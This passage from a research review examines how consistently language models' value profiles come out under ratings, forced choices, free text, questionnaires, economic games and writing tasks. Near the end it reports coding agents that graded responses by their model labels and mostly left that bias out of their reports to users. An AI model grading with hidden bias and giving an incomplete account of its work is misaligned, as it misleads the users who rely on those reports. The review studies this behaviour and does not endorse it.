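| Care, ratings | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | |
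| Honesty, text | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.70) | | |
| Privacy, text | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.50 | (0.70) | |
| Care, text | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.70) |

Honesty ratings correlate at 0.30 with honesty in free text but only at 0.10 with privacy in free text, so the two methods share something specific to honesty. But honesty ratings correlate at 0.60 with privacy ratings, so they predict how a model rates privacy much better than they predict how much honesty appears in its writing.

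Method variance would produce these numbers if 30% of the variance in each rating came from the value itself, 50% from a habit that affects all of a model's ratings equally, such as favouring the top of the scale, and 20% from noise. For free text the shares would be 30%, 40% and 30%. The values themselves would correlate with each other at one third. Repeating the questions would not remove the habit, and correcting the 0.30 correlation between the methods for unreliability only raises it to 0.40.

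But a habit that raises all of a model's ratings by the same amount doesn't change their order. Subtracting each model's average across the three values from its scores removes the habit's effect and raises the 0.30 to about 0.45. This is one reason two methods can agree better on how a model ranks its values than on how different models rank on one value.

Forced choice distorts the matrix in the opposite direction. Since a win for one value is a loss for another, scores for different values must be negatively correlated on average. With three values of equal variance, the average correlation is −0.5. Almost any correlation between methods will exceed that, so forced choice can seem to distinguish values better than it does.

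In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose splitting language models' scores into trait, method and error in the same way. For example, if a model's answers shift a lot when the question is translated but hardly at all when it is paraphrased, they would attribute the shift to translation rather than to general instability. Their framework is conceptual, and few studies have filled in a matrix with real data. Contreras computed one across 25 models but compared one questionnaire with another, so a general habit in how models answer questionnaires could have raised all the correlations.

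*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) offers a fuller example, though it concerns personality traits in models that imitate human users. Different measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average in the main dataset, and at 0.69 and 0.61 in two others. In those two, 75% and 63% of the tests met all three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always met them. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity met the criteria for discriminant validity only about 30 to 65% of the time, perhaps because the two traits are so similar. A value profile that lists both "honesty" and "transparency" could easily have the same problem, even if every method agreed about both.

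### The same situations, asked three ways

In the STONIC benchmark, by Chetvergov and colleagues, each model responded to the same situations with ratings, choices and free text. The benchmark covered 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the model. Twenty were chat models and 15 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

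The 5,144 situations came from four existing collections: 3,000 dilemmas about the use of AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. The social situations each had five possible responses, and the others had two. The models rated each response separately, then chose between responses in pairs, with every pair shown in both orders. They also wrote their own answer without seeing the responses. A standard human questionnaire brought the total to 27,944 requests per configuration.

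The simplest comparison is whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. Chetvergov and colleagues scored each pair of responses as 1 if it did, 0 if it chose the lower-rated response, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers to score, and ten of them passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Their median score was 0.73, where 0.50 would mean no relationship between ratings and choices. The highest was 0.86, for Qwen3.6 27B.

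All 17 favoured the higher-rated response in all four collections, and the other seven fell short because too many of their answers were missing or in the wrong format. Most of the 18 configurations without a result were base models, which often failed to answer in the required form. A score of 0.73 understates how often choices follow ratings when the ratings differ. If 30% of the pairs were tied, for example, the model would have chosen the higher-rated response in 83% of the remaining pairs.

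That test compares responses but does not identify the values they express. To build value profiles, Chetvergov and colleagues used an automatic scorer to label each text for the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. They then ranked the ten values for each model and method.

| Methods compared | Median rank correlation within a model | Range across models |
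|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Human questionnaire and free text | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

With only ten values to rank, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant for a single model. So for a typical model, the ranking from free text can't be distinguished from one unrelated to its ratings or choices. Choices and free text probably still have something in common, because their correlation was positive in all 23 configurations where it could be calculated, although some of the models are related, so these results aren't all independent.

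The gap between 0.73 and the two lower figures is partly a result of the method. The rating and choice profiles both depend on the scorer's labels for the same prewritten responses. If the scorer wrongly labels a response as showing security, a model that rates it highly and chooses it will appear to value security in both profiles. The free-text profile depends on labels for new answers, so its errors don't tend to match those in the other two profiles in this way.

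Averaged over the models with usable data, the values ranked as follows.

| Value | Human questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
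| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Power ranks at or near the bottom with every method. Conformity comes ninth in the questionnaire and first in the ratings, and achievement comes last in the ratings but fourth in free text. Some of these differences may arise because the columns average different sets of models, from 14 for the questionnaire to 34 for free text. In free text, the top value also varied by situation, with security first in the AI dilemmas and the short moral choices, conformity in the everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in the social situations.

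In a scenario about a divorce, GLM-4.7 Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between pairs of responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When asked to write its own answer, the model recommended seeing a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control. All three are reasonable advice, and a person might well endorse them all. They conflict only when someone tries to turn them into a single ranking of the model's values.

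### Option order and the model's own answer

Of the 18 configurations whose choices depended on the order of the options, ten favoured the first position and eight the second, so these effects mostly cancel out in the average across models, which shows only a 2-point preference for the first. Ministral 8B had the strongest preference, picking the first option 66% of the time. A model that chose the same response in both orders would pick the first position once per pair, or 50% of the time. To reach 66%, Ministral must have picked the first position both times in at least 31% of pairs, and testing only one order would have made those choices look like preferences between the responses.

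Chetvergov and colleagues also paired each model's free answer with the prewritten responses and asked the model to choose, again in both orders. They scored a comparison as +1 if the model's own answer won both times, −1 if the prewritten response did, and 0 if the winner changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own answers, with average scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. In the median configuration, the model therefore chose its own answer in both orders at least 79% of the time.

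Models' preference for their own answers over the prewritten ones is the most consistent result in the study, but it may have little to do with values. A model may prefer its own answer because it is more detailed or because its style is familiar. Pairing that answer with another model's answer of similar length would help separate these explanations. But the result does reveal a limitation of the forced choices. If a model usually prefers its own answer, most of those choices were between two responses it would not have given.

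### When the scorers disagree

Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers over the free answers, and the scorers often disagreed. Two of them used the same classifier, one on each sentence and the other on the whole answer, and they agreed on the most prominent value in 82% of answers. The main scorer, which produced the profiles above, agreed with the sentence-by-sentence one in only 31%. Another scorer found several values in almost every answer, usually with the top two practically tied, so which value it ranked first means little.

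These differences also affect the overall profile. The main scorer ranked universalism ninth out of ten, while another scorer ranked it first using the same extracted statements.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. An answer can mention power to criticise it, and a scorer that detects mentions will rate that answer differently from one that detects support. But some of the disagreement is error. Chetvergov and colleagues had three people label which values were present in 200 answers, and compared the scorers with the majority view. The main scorer would rank a value that was present above one that was absent about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scorer would do so 89% of the time, though its scores were available for only 91 of the answers. The test does not entirely suit the main scorer, which was designed to detect whether a text supports or opposes a value.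 Even so, using that scorer probably makes the correlations between free text and the other methods lower than they would be with a better one.

People also found the task hard. Two annotators agreed on whether a value was present 74% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A more accurate scorer can't remove the disagreement that comes from the texts themselves.

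### Letting the model decline to choose

A model can support two values at once in ratings and free text, but not in a forced choice. Mahajan and colleagues tested how much this restriction matters by comparing how 24 models ranked 16 values in answers to abstract questions (stated rankings) with the rankings implied by their answers to written dilemmas (revealed rankings). Some versions of the test allowed the neutral answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends".

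When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. It was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract questions raised it to about 0.7, and raised it for most other models too. Allowing neutral answers in both lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

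Both changes largely result from leaving neutral answers out of the rankings. Each value is compared with 15 others. Suppose that a model has firm preferences in five of honesty's comparisons and five of privacy's, and that honesty wins four of its five while privacy wins one. If the model has to answer the other ten comparisons for each value anyway, something incidental, such as the order of the options, may decide them. If those answers are like coin tosses, honesty averages nine wins and privacy six, but honesty ties with privacy or ranks below it about 13% of the time. Most values in a list of 16 are closer together than these two, so arbitrary answers can change much of the ranking. If the model can give a neutral answer instead, and the researcher drops those answers, honesty wins 80% of its remaining comparisons and privacy 20%.

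The same rule can remove nearly all the dilemma data. If a model gives a neutral answer to 98% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left for ranking 16 values. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases, so correlations near zero, and some below it, are expected and don't show that the model acts against its stated values.

Dropping neutral answers can also distort a ranking directly. Suppose one value wins its only decisive comparison and the other 14 are neutral, while a second value wins 12 comparisons, loses one and has two neutral answers. If neutral answers are dropped, the first value ranks higher, with a win rate of 100% against 92%. Counting each neutral answer as half a win gives 53% and 87%, which seems much closer to the truth. Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out because keeping them produces many ties, but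 they conclude that future studies should model neutrality explicitly.

The two neutral answers mean different things. "Equal Preference" suggests that neither value matters more, while a model that answers "Depends" could put privacy far ahead of honesty in one situation and far behind it in another. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends". Excluding both answers makes the two models look alike.

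The 0.7 therefore describes only the comparisons in which the model chose one option over the other. Forced choice fills in the rest of the ranking, so a reader can't tell which of the 16 positions reflect a preference. The protocol also affected conclusions about model capability. More capable models had higher correlations when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (0.58 across 16 models), but the relationship was not significant in the other two versions.

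Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas. If the gap arose because models don't recall their stated priorities, the reminder should have narrowed it. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models.

### Three readings of one answer

Even a single multiple-choice question can give different results depending on how the researcher reads the model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three common ways of reading it. The first uses the probability the model assigns to each option label, such as "A", and the second uses the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree". In the third, the researcher has the model write its answer several times and counts how often it gives each option.

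Counting written answers is the easiest method to understand, but it can miss minority answers. Shen and colleagues give the example of an option with a 10% probability. If a researcher takes five samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely answers rarer still, there is an 81% chance that the option never appears. Reading the labels can go wrong because models often treat "A" with a space before it as a different symbol from "A" without one. Reading the wrong one can change the apparent answer to more than half the questions.

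Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models from several families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They varied the prompt, for instance by adding a worked example or starting the model's reply for it. They also reversed the order of the option labels and replaced the letters with numbers. None of these changes affects the meaning of the question, but they noticeably changed the results of all three methods. Using the probability of the whole answer was the most stable method overall, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones with every method. Models that were sensitive to the wording of the prompt also tended to be sensitive to the options, so an evaluator who finds one problem will probably find the other.

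Shen and colleagues also checked whether the measured values responded to relevant information, because a method that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless. When the prompt included a person's country, the answers generally moved closer to that country's survey results. For several models, including Llama 3.1 70B, this shift showed in the probabilities but hardly at all in the written answers.

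They also checked whether a model's values were related to its views on specific actions. For example, one survey question is about how important family is. In a matching scenario, someone's spouse suggests that elderly parents move in with them, and the person either prepares a room or suggests a nearby assisted living facility. The models rated how much they favoured each action. The correlation between these ratings and the survey answers was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models it was absent or negative. The highest correlations were about 0.4, for written answers from two mid-sized Qwen models.

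These correlations are low, but the test may make the methods look worse than they are. GPT-4 wrote and checked the scenarios, and people did not review all of them. Someone who values family highly could reasonably think that assisted living is the best option for a frail parent, in which case the scenario would have caused the mismatch. The test also provides little evidence about conduct, because the models rated actions without taking them. It compares general opinions with specific ones, and a low correlation between them is a reason to be wary of any profile based on general questions alone.

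### Keeping to a single format

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) responds to these disagreements by using only one method, citing the near-zero correlation between questionnaire and free text in STONIC as a reason. The benchmark contains 224 scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. It places 20 models on two scales used in cross-national survey research, one running from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to personal emancipation.

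Didenko and colleagues' review of earlier work shows no agreement on the best format. One group of researchers found that models' survey choices become almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Others found that cultural patterns became stronger when models could answer freely, and a third group found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. Rating scales have another well-documented problem. Questionnaires often pair opposite statements, such as "I am usually punctual" and "I am often late", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues in which the models tended to agree with both or disagree with both. This tendency accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's.

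GYROval avoids that problem by using forced choices between concrete actions, but its results show that a model's value profile can change even when the format stays the same. The scenarios put the model in four roles. Models chose the secular or emancipated option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67% when giving advice, 62% when choosing on someone's behalf, and 57% when acting as an agent. Different roles used different scenarios, so the role may not explain all of the 22-point gap. But the size of the shift varied widely between models. On the emancipation scale, DeepSeek v3.2 moved by 7 points between its most extreme roles, and GigaChat 2 Max by 46.

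Didenko and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of models was more stable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but T-lite was 19th on the emancipation scale in one role and 4th in another. On average, the rankings in two different roles correlated at 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. These correlations are clearly lower than the 0.80 and 0.56 or so that perfectly stable models would have reached, given the small number of scenarios per role. Changing the language from English to Russian had less effect, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.79, and changing the temperature had almost none.

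The rankings may also look more stable than they are, because the main experiment always showed the two options in the same order. The secular or emancipated option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would seem more secular and more emancipated in every role, and its rank would stay high for reasons unrelated to its values. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details. They plan to repeat the experiment with both orders for some of the models.

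## Testing a profile against what the model does

Several tests of a model's values can agree and still be wrong about how it behaves. If training has taught a model to present itself as honest, it will probably rate honesty highly, choose it over other values and defend it in an essay. These results would match, but they wouldn't show whether the model would tell a user when their business plan is hopeless.

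Testing a profile requires an outside criterion, which is a record of behaviour that doesn't come from the profile's own questions. Suppose a profile ranks privacy above helpfulness for one model and below it for another. A useful criterion might be how often each model includes customers' personal details in a sales report when they would be useful but nobody asked for them. The task has to leave room for either choice, because it can't distinguish two models that never include the details. The count also has to be fairly reliable, since a profile can't predict random variation. Whoever scores the reports should not share the profile's likely errors, which can be hard to arrange.

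### A questionnaire written for language models

Earlier comparisons of models' self-descriptions with their behaviour mostly used human personality tests, so a poor match could simply mean that traits such as extraversion don't suit models. The 300 items by Contreras, which 25 models answered 30 times, avoid this problem because they concern models' own habits. Among the 240 items that are direct statements, Contreras looked for groups on which the models' ratings rose and fell together. A hundred statements formed five groups:

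- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (originality and confident opinions)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue)

These are habits rather than values such as honesty, so the study is only indirect evidence about value profiles. Still, if models can't describe how cautious or long-winded they are, there is less reason to trust their descriptions of anything harder to observe.

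The questionnaire is excellent by the usual internal standards. Internal consistency was at least 0.93 for all five scales, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the other 15.

For the outside criterion, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each habit, that invited the behaviour without requiring it. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a bold model might answer with strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 samples in total. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these samples on all five habits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the full set, except that each skipped answers from its own developer's models.

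| Correlation across 25 models | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' own descriptions agreed little with either. That agreement averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even moderate agreement on average. The intervals for individual habits are much wider.

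Unreliable human ratings don't explain the result. The ratings were reliable enough that a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the habit. Correcting for unreliability still left four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26.

The most telling failure is that the models' self-reports did not reflect differences in how guarded they were. Those differences were clear, because human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other habit, and people and judges agreed about it most closely. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above.

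This result calls for caution partly because only four of the 20 requests were designed to test guardedness. On those four, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35, although the interval again included zero. An earlier version of the analysis had also reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in how some items counted towards the score.

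Verbosity is the partial exception, although its correlation of 0.40 is too uncertain to rule out zero. Self-reported verbosity did not predict the length of the answers (0.12). It was somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35), so self-reports may partly reflect how much a model adds to an answer, but not how long the answer is.

Direct statements and scenarios are both forms of self-report, but the correlation between them was near zero (−0.07), so they disagreed about the models as badly as self-report and behaviour did. The problem could therefore be specific to rating scales, and Contreras suggests that a survey may bring out a "survey-taking" persona that doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Even if so, the survey would still be a poor way to predict what a model does in ordinary conversation.

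### How two methods can share a bias

On responsiveness, self-report seemed to pass the test when the judges were models (0.53) but fail it when they were people (0.18). Both groups rated answers from the same models, and their ratings agreed at 0.59.

This can happen when two methods share a bias. Suppose that 50% of the variance in the model judges' scores comes from how the rated models behave, and 40% from an idea, picked up in training, of what a good assistant sounds like. Suppose also that the same idea accounts for 60% of the variance in self-reports, which don't depend on behaviour at all, and that behaviour accounts for 60% of the variance in human ratings. The rest of the variance in all three is noise.

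| Invented example | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-report and model judges | 0.49 |
| Human ratings and model judges | 0.55 |
| Self-report and human ratings | 0 |

A developer who saw only the first two correlations would conclude that self-report measures behaviour, but in this example self-report contains no information about behaviour. Adding more model judges would not reveal the mistake, because judges that acquired the same taste in training would also agree with one another.

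Contreras's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If all three sets of scores shared a single cause, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, or about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it wouldn't be after correcting for multiple comparisons across the five habits.

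Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the pattern. When Contreras removed their effects, the correlation between self-report and judges rose to 0.67. Length did influence the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If self-report and judges do have something in common on responsiveness, it must be subtler than these features.

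The same risk applies whenever one kind of system produces both of the things being compared. If language models write the dilemmas, answer them and label the values in the answers, the resulting profiles may agree because the models share tendencies. Human ratings of even a few hundred samples would provide an independent check, which more model ratings can't.

### When the "behaviour" is another question

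Many studies avoid the effort of collecting behaviour by comparing a model's answers about general principles with its choices in specific written scenarios. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) did this with 23 general questions on topics including morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity. They asked each question in ten wordings and took the share of answers favouring a principle as the model's stated preference. They then presented scenarios in which each option represented one of the competing principles, and took the share of choices favouring the principle as the model's revealed preference.

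The simplest measure of the gap is the absolute difference between the two shares. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the general answers and follows it in 60% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.3. Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another. With s for the stated share and c for the share in context, it is

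c ln(c / s) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c) / (1 − s)).

A fall from 90% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.31, while a fall from 60% to 30% gives 0.18. The first is larger because the model's general answers were closer to unanimous, which made departures from them more surprising.

The average absolute deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.617) and least on fairness (0.203). The average divergences were further apart, at 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini, and Gu and colleagues infer that context affects GPT's underlying principles more deeply. That inference goes too far, because both measures come from the same visible answers. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For one question about risk, Gemini has an absolute deviation of 0.312 but a divergence of zero, which would require the two shares to be identical. The absolute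 deviations are therefore safer to rely on.

Gu and colleagues left out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions even though the prompts required a choice. Mahajan and colleagues found that the treatment of neutral answers can largely determine how well stated and revealed preferences agree.

A model can show a large deviation without breaking its own principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five, but not into two people to save five. If it had agreed in all ten wordings, the deviation across these two scenarios would be 0.5. Someone who counts only lives should swerve both times, but the general question asked only about sacrificing one.

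In another case, GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When a colleague who contributed less than others wanted equal bonuses, GPT-4.1 attributed the request to self-interest. When the scenario put the model in that colleague's place, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. People make similar excuses for themselves, and the change is worth knowing about. But neither answer contradicts the stated principle, because the scenario asks about motives, not about how anyone should be paid.

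Above all, the revealed preferences in this study are answers to two-option questions. They show that a model's general principles are a poor guide to its choices in specific scenarios, but not whether those choices are a better guide to what the model would do with a real payroll.

### Inferring preferences from play

In a game with several rounds, a model's actions at least affect the later rounds it has to play. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared preferences inferred from such games with preferences inferred from standard economic questions for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

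The questions came from fifteen choice instruments, ten established and five new. Some asked the model to divide money between itself and a passive recipient, and others asked it to choose between money for itself and money for an environmental cause. The three games were social dilemmas, in which self-interest can conflict with the common good. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

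In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the contributor more than it returns but benefits the partner. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their remaining tokens if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, the number is the effort each player puts into harvesting a shared resource that can run out. Games lasted one to five rounds, and the model knew the partner's rule in advance. The experimenters reported each game's environmental outcome separately from the money.

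A low contribution can mean that a model doesn't care about its partner, but it could also be a mistake. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences and decision-making errors together. They began with a formula for how much an agent values an outcome:

value = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + eE] / 10

X is the agent's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e express how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1 (q is negative for an agent that prefers inequality). The share a measures altruism. An agent with a = 0 counts only its own money, and an agent with a = 0.5 counts both players' money equally.

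Suppose that only money matters and that each token contributed in the last round returns 0.6 to the contributor, for a net loss of 0.4, and 0.8 to the partner. An agent with an altruism of 0.5 weighs this as a net gain (0.5 × −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2) and should contribute everything, while an agent with an altruism of 0 should contribute nothing.

Real choices are less tidy, so the next step converts these values into probabilities. Better actions are more likely, but five further numbers allow for imperfect decisions:

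- how closely choices follow the calculated values
- how heavily the agent discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only one round ahead
- how much it tends to repeat its previous action
- how often it picks at random

The researchers can then calculate how probable the observed choices are under any combination of preferences and errors. If a combination gives a 30% chance to a contribution of four tokens, and the model contributed four, they multiply that combination's score by 0.3. Combinations that repeatedly give high probabilities to the model's actual choices score best. The result is a range of plausible preferences.

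Varying the scenarios helps to distinguish carelessness from altruism. A careless agent contributes erratically whatever the returns are, while an altruistic one contributes more as the benefit to the partner grows. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much the choices varied. They acknowledge that different mixtures of selfishness and short-sightedness can still sometimes explain the same choices.

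Without instructions about what to value, all three models looked much less selfish in the instruments than in the games. Altruism was around 0.5 in the instruments and close to 0 in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the instruments and lower in the games, in some cases almost zero. Concern about equality was close to zero in both.

To see whether these differences mattered in practice, Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the instruments to predict what the models would do in the final round of each game. In every game, all three models kept more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

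But the instruments and games may not have measured the same preference. In the instruments, the other person was a passive recipient, while in the games it was a partner with its own tokens and choices. Someone can give to strangers and still play to win without being inconsistent. For environmental outcomes, the instruments offered money for a stated cause or the retirement of European emission permits, while the games used abstract units, and a model might reasonably care more about the causes and permits. These differences make the gap less surprising, but an evaluator who had used the instruments to predict the model's behavior in the games would still have been wrong.

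### Predicting one game from another

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 written persona profiles, such as one that cares only about the environment or one that cares equally about its own money and other people's. The estimated preferences followed the instructions well for the 23 profiles with a definite target. Across all preference weights, intended and estimated values correlated at 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the instruments.

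Some large failures don't show up in the averages. The persona that cares only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. Its weight averaged 0.985 in the collective-risk game and 0.945 in the instruments, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. Harvesting less in that game can increase a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so some choices in the game may not distinguish greed from environmental concern. The persona that cares only about money, whoever receives it, should have a money weight of 1, but its weight averaged 0.626 in the instruments.

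The researchers then used the preferences and decision-making errors estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. The benchmark was an agent that had exactly the intended preferences and almost never made a mistake.

| What the transferred model had to predict | Result compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| The most likely choice | As good or better in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game |
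| The probability of the choice made | Better in every case |
| The spread of choices from 0 to 10 | Better in every case |
| How often each choice occurs | Better except from the common-pool to the public goods game |
| The resulting money and environmental outcomes | Mixed, but better in every transfer from the collective-risk game |

The losses on the first measure were small. For Qwen, they occurred in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse, in transfers from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk game was the best source of predictions for the other two games on every measure and for every model, perhaps because it shares features with both.

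So behaviour in one game helps predict behaviour in another. But the benchmark is fairly easy to beat on the second measure, because an agent that almost never errs gives very little probability to any choice except its favourite. The transferred model also carries over information about how erratic the AI system is, so its success isn't all due to preferences.

A more important limitation for value profiles is that these transfers used models with persona instructions, whereas the large gap between instruments and games appeared in models without them. An explicit instruction may make behaviour more consistent across settings, so a developer who profiles a model under one persona should not assume that the result transfers as well to the model's default behaviour.

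### Choices, effort and longer tasks

An agent at work usually isn't asked to choose between outcomes, so its preferences might instead show in how well it does the job. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes from those choices. The rankings were highly consistent, predicting 94.4% of the choices that hadn't been used to make them.

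Each model then wrote competition entries: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome near the top in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three language models that were not told what was at stake judged which of the two entries was better. Using language models as judges is less of a concern here than in Contreras's study, because both entries came from the same model and a general bias would affect them equally.

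| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome rather than a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause rather than no cause | 40.5% |

The outcome a model preferred in its own ranking made no detectable difference to its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, although the appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of them. The models therefore had room to improve, and the judges could tell when they did. The models also did worse work when that work would benefit a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the consequences.

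This result is partly reassuring, since most users would want a model to translate equally well whichever country's citizens benefit. It doesn't prove that the rankings are meaningless, because a conscientious translator with strong political opinions would produce the same result. Zhou and Ackerman mention related work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on performance.

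In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, by contrast, simple self-reports predicted choices that were supposed to be random. They asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT, Gemini and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomise. The exploratory experiment on money transfers, where models tried harder for recipients they favoured, also suggests that preferences can sometimes affect effort.

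In a longer task, Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade a file of written responses. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher marks to responses labelled Claude 3 Opus than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of responses. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The agents' reports to the user mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced the marks. A questionnaire would also be unlikely to reveal this bias, because a model asked whether it grades fairly would probably say yes.

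These results suggest that elicited preferences are more likely to show in what a model picks or recommends than in how well it performs tasks. But the evidence comes from a handful of tasks, and the money-transfer experiment doesn't fit the pattern.

Studies of agents in longer tasks more often assign the agent a value than measure the values it already has. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), for example, added human values to the instructions of agents that use websites. Agents with the same value took similar sequences of actions on a given task, while agents with different values diverged. Instructions can therefore shape behaviour over many steps, much as personas did in the games. Few studies have come close to the harder test, which is to profile an agent without such instructions, record what the profile predicts, and then watch the agent work for hours.

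### Behaviour samples are methods too

A fair objection is that none of these criteria gives direct access to a model's values either. Contreras's requests, the social dilemmas and the writing competition are all artificial situations, each with its own errors. In that case, a mismatch between a questionnaire and a behaviour sample is just another disagreement between two methods, with no reason to blame the questionnaire.

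Individual human ratings in Contreras's study agreed only modestly with one another, but the model-level scores were usable because each averaged dozens of ratings. Word counts can also be inaccurate. Contreras counted phrases typical of refusals as an objective measure of guardedness, but human raters tended to find models that used more of them *less* guarded (a correlation of −0.42). The count had probably picked up polite deflections, and Contreras disregarded it.

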